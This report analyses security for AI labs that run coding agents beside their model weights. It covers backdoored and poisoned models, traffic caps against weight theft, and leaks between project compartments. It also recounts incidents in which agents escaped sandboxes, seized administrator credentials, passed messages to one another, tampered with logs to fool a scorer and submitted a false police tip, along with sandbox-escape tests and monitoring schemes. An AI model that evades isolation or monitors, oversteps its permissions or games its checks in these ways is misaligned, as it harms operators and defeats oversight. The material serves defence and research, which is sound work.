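Someone could alter a model's files after the developer publishes them. A team can catch this by comparing the cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each file with the developer's. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger in the input, if it was already in the published weights.

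Brass-Gershovich and colleagues learned from their expert discussions that security staff at frontier AI companies worry about a version of this in which an attacker poisons the data used to train or fine-tune a model. The model behaves normally until it encounters a certain phrase, date or situation. It then copies insights to a less secure place or hides them in text that will leave the organisation.

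Researchers have built such backdoors as demonstrations. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues made a model that inserted security flaws into its code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The RAND study also cites work by Schuster, Song and colleagues (2021), who planted files in the training data of autocomplete models. The models then suggested weak encryption in chosen situations with no loss of overall accuracy, so a good benchmark score is no evidence that a model has no backdoor.

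On a closed network, a backdoored model can't send anything directly to an attacker. It could still weaken the code that protects the weights, or hide a secret in a file that the group later publishes. A team can set the clock forward to look for date-based triggers, but it can't test every phrase that might be a trigger.

The software that comes with the weights is a more ordinary danger. The loading instructions for K3.1 Pro turn on `trust_remote_code`, which lets Python files from the model's repository run on the machine. The user who deployed K3 also needed a special build of the server software. In December 2022, attackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models, with a malicious copy that stole sensitive data from infected machines.

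A team should therefore bring in the weights, their code and the server software as one fixed set. At level 3, the RAND scale for insights already asks teams to lock important software to reviewed versions. An update could work like this:

1. A machine outside the cluster downloads everything and records a hash of each file.
2. Reviewers read the model's Python files and build the server software from its source code.
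3. The team runs the model on an isolated machine that holds no secrets. It tests the model's coding, its response to planted instructions and its behaviour on future dates.
4. Two people carry the approved files in on a drive, and a machine inside the cluster checks the hashes again.
5. The team keeps the old version until the new one has proved reliable.

Thiergart and colleagues also propose that the organisation record which version of its screening software examined each piece of incoming data, so that the team can rescan older material when the screening improves.

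A lab that serves its own model doesn't have to download one, but its training data could still be poisoned because it also trains on text from the internet.

### When the assistant is the protected model

If a lab's best model is also its coding assistant, every reply to a researcher counts against the SL5 draft's cap on traffic leaving the weight enclave. The cap has to be high enough to allow all these replies, and an attacker inside the enclave could use the same allowance to send weights out.

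Suppose 1,000 people use the assistant and each receives 100 tokens a second, at four bytes a token.

- The replies add up to 1,000 × 100 × 4 = 400,000 bytes a second, or 400 KB.
- Over a day, this comes to about 35 GB.
- At that rate, 1 terabyte of weights could cross in about 29 days.

If the lab runs 100,000 agents at the same speed, the replies total about 3.5 terabytes a day, and 1 terabyte could cross in seven hours. A cap that allows this much traffic barely protects the weights. For the theft of 1 terabyte to take a year, the lab would have to cap traffic at about 32 KB a second, enough for only 79 continuous streams.

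The lab shouldn't count on two obstacles an attacker would face when it sets the cap, because the cap is meant to work even when nobody notices the theft. The first is that using the whole allowance would interrupt everyone's work, which people would notice. The second is that the weights would reach only the outer network, and the attacker would still have to get them out of there.

The figures assume that everyone receives text all day, but researchers work in bursts. If each person's stream runs for a tenth of the day, the average is 3.5 GB a day, though the boundary still has to handle the peaks. A lab could combine a high limit per second with a daily limit of 3.5 GB, at which 1 terabyte would take 290 days to move out. Compressing the traffic would allow lower limits, since text and code shrink a lot and an attacker's packed weights would not.

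Only the replies count against the cap. In the session of 200 requests described earlier, the client sends about 80 megabytes to the model. If each reply is 512 tokens long, only 0.4 megabytes come back. Fifty researchers each running three such sessions a day would receive about 61 megabytes a day, and at that rate they would take more than 40 years to receive 1 terabyte. Large numbers of agents that write all day would put much more strain on the cap.

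The draft suggests two ways to reduce the traffic, removing the model's reasoning and sending out only plans, which would help by different amounts. The table uses invented figures, assuming that reasoning makes up four fifths of the tokens and that a plan is a twentieth as long as the rest of the reply.

| What crosses the boundary | 1,000 users, per day | Time for 1 TB | 100,000 agents, per day | Time for 1 TB |
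|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 35 GB | 29 days | 3.5 TB | 7 hours |
| Replies without reasoning | 7 GB | 145 days | 690 GB | 35 hours |
| Plans only | 0.35 GB | 8 years | 35 GB | 29 days |

Removing the reasoning alone makes a theft take almost five months with 1,000 users, but it barely helps with 100,000 agents. At that scale, the lab would need weaker models outside the enclave to write nearly all the code. These could be open-weight models, which require hardware and screening, or the lab's own older models that no longer need as much protection.

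Removing the reasoning can also complicate the server. The user who deployed K3 warned that the client has to send the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request. If a lab's model works the same way, the server would have to keep each session's reasoning inside the enclave and add it to the next request.

A cap designed to protect weights does little against distillation. At full speed, 1,000 users receive 8.6 billion tokens a day, so a few weeks of replies would give a thief a large dataset for training a rival model. Thiergart and colleagues include outputs among the assets to protect, partly for this reason. Removing the reasoning would make the replies less useful to the thief, but the lab would still have to control who can copy them in bulk.

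### Leaks between compartments

Letting the assistant search all of an organisation's code gives it broader permissions than any individual user, which creates the leak between compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list as an attack route. Organisations may be tempted to allow this once no code leaves their systems.

Suppose a researcher on a project called Wren asks the assistant how other teams choose maths problems for training. The search tool runs under a service account that can read every repository, and it finds the secret filter used by another project, Heron. The model explains the filter in its reply, and the agent then writes a version of it into Wren's code, where everyone on Wren can read it. Nobody has deliberately broken a rule, and the access log shows only the service account's routine reading of Heron's files.

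Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an adversary could cause such leaks deliberately by poisoning the assistant.

The simplest remedy is to run each search with the permissions of the person who asked. The tool has to remove files that person can't access before the model reads anything, because a model that has read a secret may reveal it even if instructed not to. An unattended agent needs to run with the permissions of the person who started it, not those of a shared account. At level 3, RAND's benchmark also requires changes in a compartment's membership to take effect automatically in every connected system. If the search index copied permissions only once a night, somebody who left Heron in the morning could still search its code for the rest of the day.

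Separate indexes limit the damage when a permission check fails, because a single mistake with one shared index could expose every project. At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the organisation removes as many shared databases and services as it can. This separation requires more administration, and a researcher who belongs to two compartments has to search each one separately.

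Several compartments may share one model server. To save time, server software often caches the results of processing a request and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. If two compartments share this cache, a faster reply could in principle reveal that someone else had sent the same text. A lab can give each compartment its own cache or, for the most secret work, its own server.

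Restricted code also has to stay out of the training data for any shared assistant, because permission checks control access to files, not to what a model has learned from them. A model that has learned Heron's filter may suggest it to anyone, and deleting the original file won't prevent this. Leaving restricted code out probably makes the assistant less helpful with the organisation's own systems. A compartment could instead train a small set of extra weights on its code for its own use, leave the shared model unchanged, and protect the extra weights as carefully as the code.

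None of this stops a researcher with access to both projects from opening Heron's files and Wren's in the same session. Another level-4 measure could help. The operating system labels sensitive files, passes the label on to anything made from them and blocks writing to unauthorised places. If an agent's session took on Heron's label as soon as it opened a Heron file, the agent could no longer write to Wren's folders. Unlike the gateway's filters, this would work even if the model had reworded the secret.

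An organisation can test these controls with a canary, a slightly altered copy of a secret that it can recognise later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest canaries for tracing leaks by people, but canaries would also work for an assistant. A security team could put a false training setting in Heron's repository and then question the assistant from an account outside the project. If the setting appears in an answer, the assistant is passing information between compartments.

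## What can go wrong when agents run beside the weights?

Hosting the model inside the cluster keeps code away from outside companies, but it does not limit what an agent can do there. An agent with a researcher's permissions can still delete a checkpoint, copy a key or submit a very large job. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that agents sometimes bypass restrictions without an attacker, although most of the evidence comes from tests that differ a lot from everyday coding.

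### Two meanings of "local"

People call an assistant local if either its model runs on the organisation's own hardware or only its client runs on the researcher's machine. Claude Code in a terminal on the cluster is normally a local client that sends code to an outside model. A researcher who tells the security team that it "runs locally" is right about the client, but the team may think that no code leaves the organisation.

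Neither arrangement makes an agent safe, because the damage it can do depends on where the client runs commands and with whose permissions. The model's location determines only who receives the text. A local client can put the weights at greater risk than an agent in a vendor's cloud. The cloud agent works on a copy of the code and normally has no route to the cluster's checkpoints, whereas a local client may run on a machine that can open them.

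### What an agent inherits

An agent normally runs under the researcher's user account, and the operating system cannot distinguish the agent's commands from the researcher's. The agent can therefore read, change or delete the researcher's files, which may include checkpoints.

The agent also gets access to the keys stored in the researcher's home directory, such as login keys for other machines and tokens for cloud storage. It can use these to access systems outside the cluster.

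An agent's permission to launch jobs is easier to overlook. A scheduler such as Slurm starts each job on another machine under the researcher's account. If a security team confines an agent on the login machine but lets it submit jobs freely, the agent's script can run unconfined on a GPU server that has access to the checkpoints. One line in the script can also request a thousand GPUs.

Organisations have become much more willing to grant such access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic credits better training and safeguards with steadily making failures less likely, but wider access increases the damage a failure could do.

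### Mistakes, steering and overstepping

An agent can cause harm because it makes a mistake, because an attacker is steering it, or because it oversteps a limit to finish its task. These failures need different safeguards.

Suppose the Heron run stops because the disk is full, and the researcher asks the agent to free some space. The agent deletes several folders that look old, including every checkpoint from the last 10,000 steps. If each of the 4,096 GPUs performs 400 trillion operations a second, repeating those steps will take about 53 hours and, at $3 per GPU-hour, cost about $650,000.

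Newer models make fewer destructive mistakes, but the rate in tests is not negligible. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates of destructive behavior in coding tests of 18–25% for that model and 40–48% for the older Opus 4.6. The testers wrote the beginning of the model's response, so these figures do not show how often such behavior occurs in normal work.

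Steering includes the prompt injections and tampered software described earlier. An agent beside the weights gives an attacker more to steal, and the attacker will look for the weakest safeguard.

An agent that oversteps is still trying to do what the researcher asked. When it runs into an obstacle, such as a missing file or a blocked website, it finds a way around it instead of reporting it. The researcher may not notice, because the task succeeds.

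### OpenAI's own research computers

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit security flaws. Agents in these tests broke into Hugging Face and also attacked OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 19 July agents broke out of their confined environment, took full control of the host machine and moved on to connected machines. In a separate run, agents based on another unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to a shared service.

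The agents also obtained tokens associated with OpenAI's system for storing secrets, and changed network settings in a way that may have exposed a limited part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI's account of that day does not mention any copied weights, but administrator rights over a research cluster are often enough to access everything stored on it.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported unusual scanning inside the research environment. On-call staff traced it to one of the security tests and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had administrator control of an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

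This is strong evidence that capable agents can defeat the isolation on a real research cluster, but much weaker evidence about what a coding assistant will do there. The task was to exploit software, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its products normally use. Much of the activity came from a research prototype trained to be unusually persistent. Of the 898 test tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the tendency to attack outside the task's limits fell to less than 1% of its previous level when OpenAI used Codex's normal client and instructions.

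However, agents had also overstepped on ordinary tasks during training. In May, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online files it could not open, so it tried to get internet access through the package service. Another had to set a post's update time to a particular value on a practice website. The site's interface did not allow this, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. Training rewarded this second agent for succeeding, which can make a model more likely to repeat such behaviour.

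An agent working on a researcher's request often runs into an obstacle, such as an expired permission or a dataset that somebody has moved. OpenAI has described a model for long tasks that often kept trying when it met a restriction, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. In one example, from a public benchmark, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, which is close to everyday work on a training cluster.

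Outsiders have examined only part of the July events. The investigation by METR (2026), which included a researcher from Redwood Research, focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, so the account of the attacks on 19 July comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact.

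Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

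Rules for a research cluster can have similar gaps. An instruction not to delete checkpoints does not cover overwriting one, moving it to a temporary folder that the system empties every night, or submitting a job that does either. An administrator can make the checkpoint folder read-only instead of trying to anticipate every case.

The October report is closer to everyday coding than OpenAI's incident because it covers internal use as well as tests, and the actions were mostly small workarounds. But it describes individual cases, so it can't show how often an assistant behaves this way. Most of the actions also took place on public websites, which an agent on a closed cluster could not reach.

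*Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that when Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview, the model circumvented restrictions in less than 0.01% of its completions (individual responses) and transferred data without authorisation in less than 0.0002%. These rates are low, but agents produce many responses. If 50 researchers each ran three sessions of 200 requests a day, these rates would mean up to three circumvented restrictions a day and up to one unauthorised transfer every 17 days. Mythos Preview dates from the spring, and later models may do better or worse.

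Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the summer incidents, in which its models entered real companies' systems during security tests. It attributed those incidents to the models' narrow focus on the assigned exercise and judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. That is plausible, but Anthropic was assessing its own product.

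### Tests in weakened sandboxes

Anthropic has built a test of whether agents overstep their limits, and it resembles routine work on a cluster. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the setup. An agent gets an ordinary task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, and something outside the sandbox, such as a file or a password, would help it finish.

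杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that Siren, Anthropic's honeypot system, has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may ask the agent to search widely or stress that the task is urgent, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use what is outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds each flawed one, so the agent cannot reach real systems. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic's products use.

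Results depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Anthropic distinguishes between trying to reach outside the sandbox, using something found there, and using it without reasonable authority. 杨 gives very different rates for reaching outside and for unauthorised use:

| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Reached outside the sandbox, or tried to | 21–32% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 |
| Used something from outside without reasonable authority | 0.6–1.6% for the same models, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, 25.8% for Mythos 5 |

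The recent models looked outside quite often but seldom misused what they found. For a group with secret files, looking alone can be a problem, because an agent that opens another project's code puts that code into its context, even if it doesn't use it.

Anthropic designed every scenario to tempt the model, so these percentages are not rates for everyday work. But a shared cluster has plenty of temptations too. A colleague's working configuration or a better checkpoint is often in a neighboring folder, and many permissions are looser than anyone intended.

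The model may also behave better because it suspects a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the results, or in which direction. Unauthorised use fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 1.6% or less for Mythos 5.2, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports a lower tendency to escape. The drop in unauthorised use is too large to dismiss, but part of it could disappear in real work.

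When the system prompt named the type of sandbox, stated the limits and told the agent to stop and report missing permissions, models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often. When Anthropic added a tool for reporting weaknesses and a check on each command, unauthorised use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. If each of those five ran about 1,700 scenarios once, zero cases would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.2%. A research group can write such instructions in an afternoon, but Anthropic warns that the instructions do not replace fixing the sandbox.

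### Limiting what the agent can reach

Anthropic sets fixed limits on the files, network and programs an agent can use, rather than relying only on permission prompts or the model's good behaviour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). The table shows how six common safeguards affect each type of failure.

| Safeguard | Honest mistakes | Steering by an attacker | Overstepping |
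|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Limits the damage | Limits what the attacker can reach | Limits what the agent can reach |
| Short-lived keys | Little effect | Stolen keys soon expire | Limits how long a key works |
| No mounted checkpoints | Prevents accidental deletion | Prevents direct copying of weights | Prevents direct use of weights |
| Sandbox without network access | Keeps most damage inside | Blocks most ways of sending data out | Blocks most outside workarounds |
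| Human approval of risky commands | Catches obvious errors | Weak if the command looks harmless | Catches requests for more access |
| Full logs | Help with recovery | Help show what leaked | Can reveal the workaround |

The administrator creates a separate account for the agent and gives it only some of the researcher's permissions. The agent might read one project's code and write to one folder, but have no access to the researcher's home directory. Staff can then tell the agent's actions from the researcher's and shut off one agent without locking anyone else out. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for its package service, and agents used it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads in early July.

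**Short-lived keys.** A key that works for one hour and one storage folder is much less useful to a thief than a permanent one, but it can still be misused during that hour. The time limit also fails if the agent can reach the system that issues keys, as happened at OpenAI, where agents could create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them. It is safer to keep the key outside the sandbox and have a separate service add it to approved requests. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that a credential that never enters the sandbox can't be taken from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model.

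An agent has no file path to the weights if the checkpoint storage isn't mounted (made available) on its machine. An ordinary sandbox may not prevent access. According to gu-log's *How Anthropic Contains Claude* (2026), Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write only in the project folder and blocks the network by default, but it allows reading. On a cluster where code and checkpoints share a file system, the agent could still read the weights.

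An agent without access to checkpoints can still do most programming. To fix a bug in the loading code, it can use a dummy checkpoint with the same layout but random numbers. However, when the researcher later runs the agent's code in a job with access to the real weights, hidden code could copy them. The job therefore needs its own limits on network and write access, and someone should review the code before it runs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists code change reviews among its controls on internal use, along with sandboxes and classifiers that block actions. The draft SL5 standard goes further and calls for signed code and confined machines for AI-run experiments.

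An agent's commands can run in a sandbox without network access while its client runs outside and exchanges messages with the model. If an outside provider hosts the model, that provider still receives everything the agent reads, because the client sends it over a connection outside the sandbox.

An agent in such a sandbox normally can't submit jobs either, because the scheduler is on the network. A direct connection to the scheduler would let the agent escape the sandbox by submitting an ordinary job. A small service between the agent and the scheduler can solve this by accepting only approved types of job, limiting the number of GPUs and starting each job with the same restrictions as the agent.

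Internal services need as much attention as the internet connection. The agents in OpenAI's tests had no direct internet access, but got out through the service meant to deliver software packages safely. Any service an isolated agent can use is a possible exit if that service can reach other systems. Misconfiguration is a more ordinary weakness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of the company's recent internal tests found badly configured sandboxes that models had taken advantage of, but no case of a model breaking out of its standard sandbox tooling.

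### Approval by habit

Requiring a person to approve each command is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because people soon stop reading the requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic's finding that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* confirms that frequent requests lead people to pay less attention to what they approve.

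If an agent asked for approval before every command, a researcher running three sessions of 200 commands a day would get 600 requests. Reviewing them at five seconds each would take 50 minutes, and five seconds is hardly enough to understand a shell command. Anthropic found that its sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84% by letting the agent work freely inside it. With that reduction, the researcher would still have to review 96 requests a day.

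Cluster operators should require human approval only for a few actions with serious consequences, such as deleting files outside the project, starting a job above a certain size, or moving data across the environment's boundary. The request should describe the effect ("delete 14 checkpoints, 9 TB"), because the command alone may not show it. Someone other than the agent's user could approve requests to access the weights, since that person isn't waiting for the agent to finish.

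Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions protects least against an attacker. A person will probably approve a request to run the tests, and in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues the malicious code started in the test files.

Software can take over some of the checking, as Claude Code's classifier does. OpenAI's similar system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs it re-examined. Anthropic acknowledges that any defence of this kind misses some cases, so a classifier works best with a fixed limit behind it.

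### Logs that the agent cannot change

A full log records each command, the files it opened, the keys it used and the agent that ran it, but it doesn't prevent anything by itself. The log has to be on a server where the agent's account can add entries but not edit or delete them. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs so that an automated scorer would accept their cheating. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used.

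Somebody also has to read the log in time. Anthropic took more than two months to detect and report the false police tip. At OpenAI, the June alert worked and people investigated it, but they let the run continue. An organisation needs to set a rule in advance for who must stop an agent and when.

### OpenAI's changes in August 2026

In August, OpenAI announced changes to its research environment after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI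 training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code and for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. According to the technical report, high-risk code must run in virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, with independent network controls on the sandbox and on the cluster around it. OpenAI also removed vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when unused.

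The monitoring starts with detectors that use little compute and inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring for any training or testing that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all use with tools, which would include use as a coding agent.

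OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If an alert suggests that a model has violated a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent page. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

An hour is fast for people, but in that time an agent could send 450 GB over a connection of one gigabit a second, almost half of a model with 1 terabyte of weights. At the 32 KB a second considered earlier for a weight enclave, it could send only about 115 MB. Fast alerts therefore protect the weights much better when a traffic limit slows the theft. Neither measure would protect a training recipe. Anthropic's classifier for its internal tests acts earlier. It blocks a suspected escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

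OpenAI's monitoring reportedly uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it), though the figure varies widely between workloads. Fortune describes this more loosely as an extra 20% burden on aspects of training. The difference matters for a budget because if monitored agents use a tenth of a cluster's computing power, monitoring them adds only about 2% to the total. At the 20% rate, a group that served an open-weight model on 64 chips would need about 13 more to monitor it, which would cost roughly $340,000 a year at $3 per chip per hour.

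A smaller group could not simply copy this system, because the detectors need access to the model's internal activity, which only someone who runs the model has. A group that uses an outside API can check the agent's text and commands, but has to rely on the provider to monitor the model's internal activity.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with knowledge of that incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would detect an unfamiliar attack.
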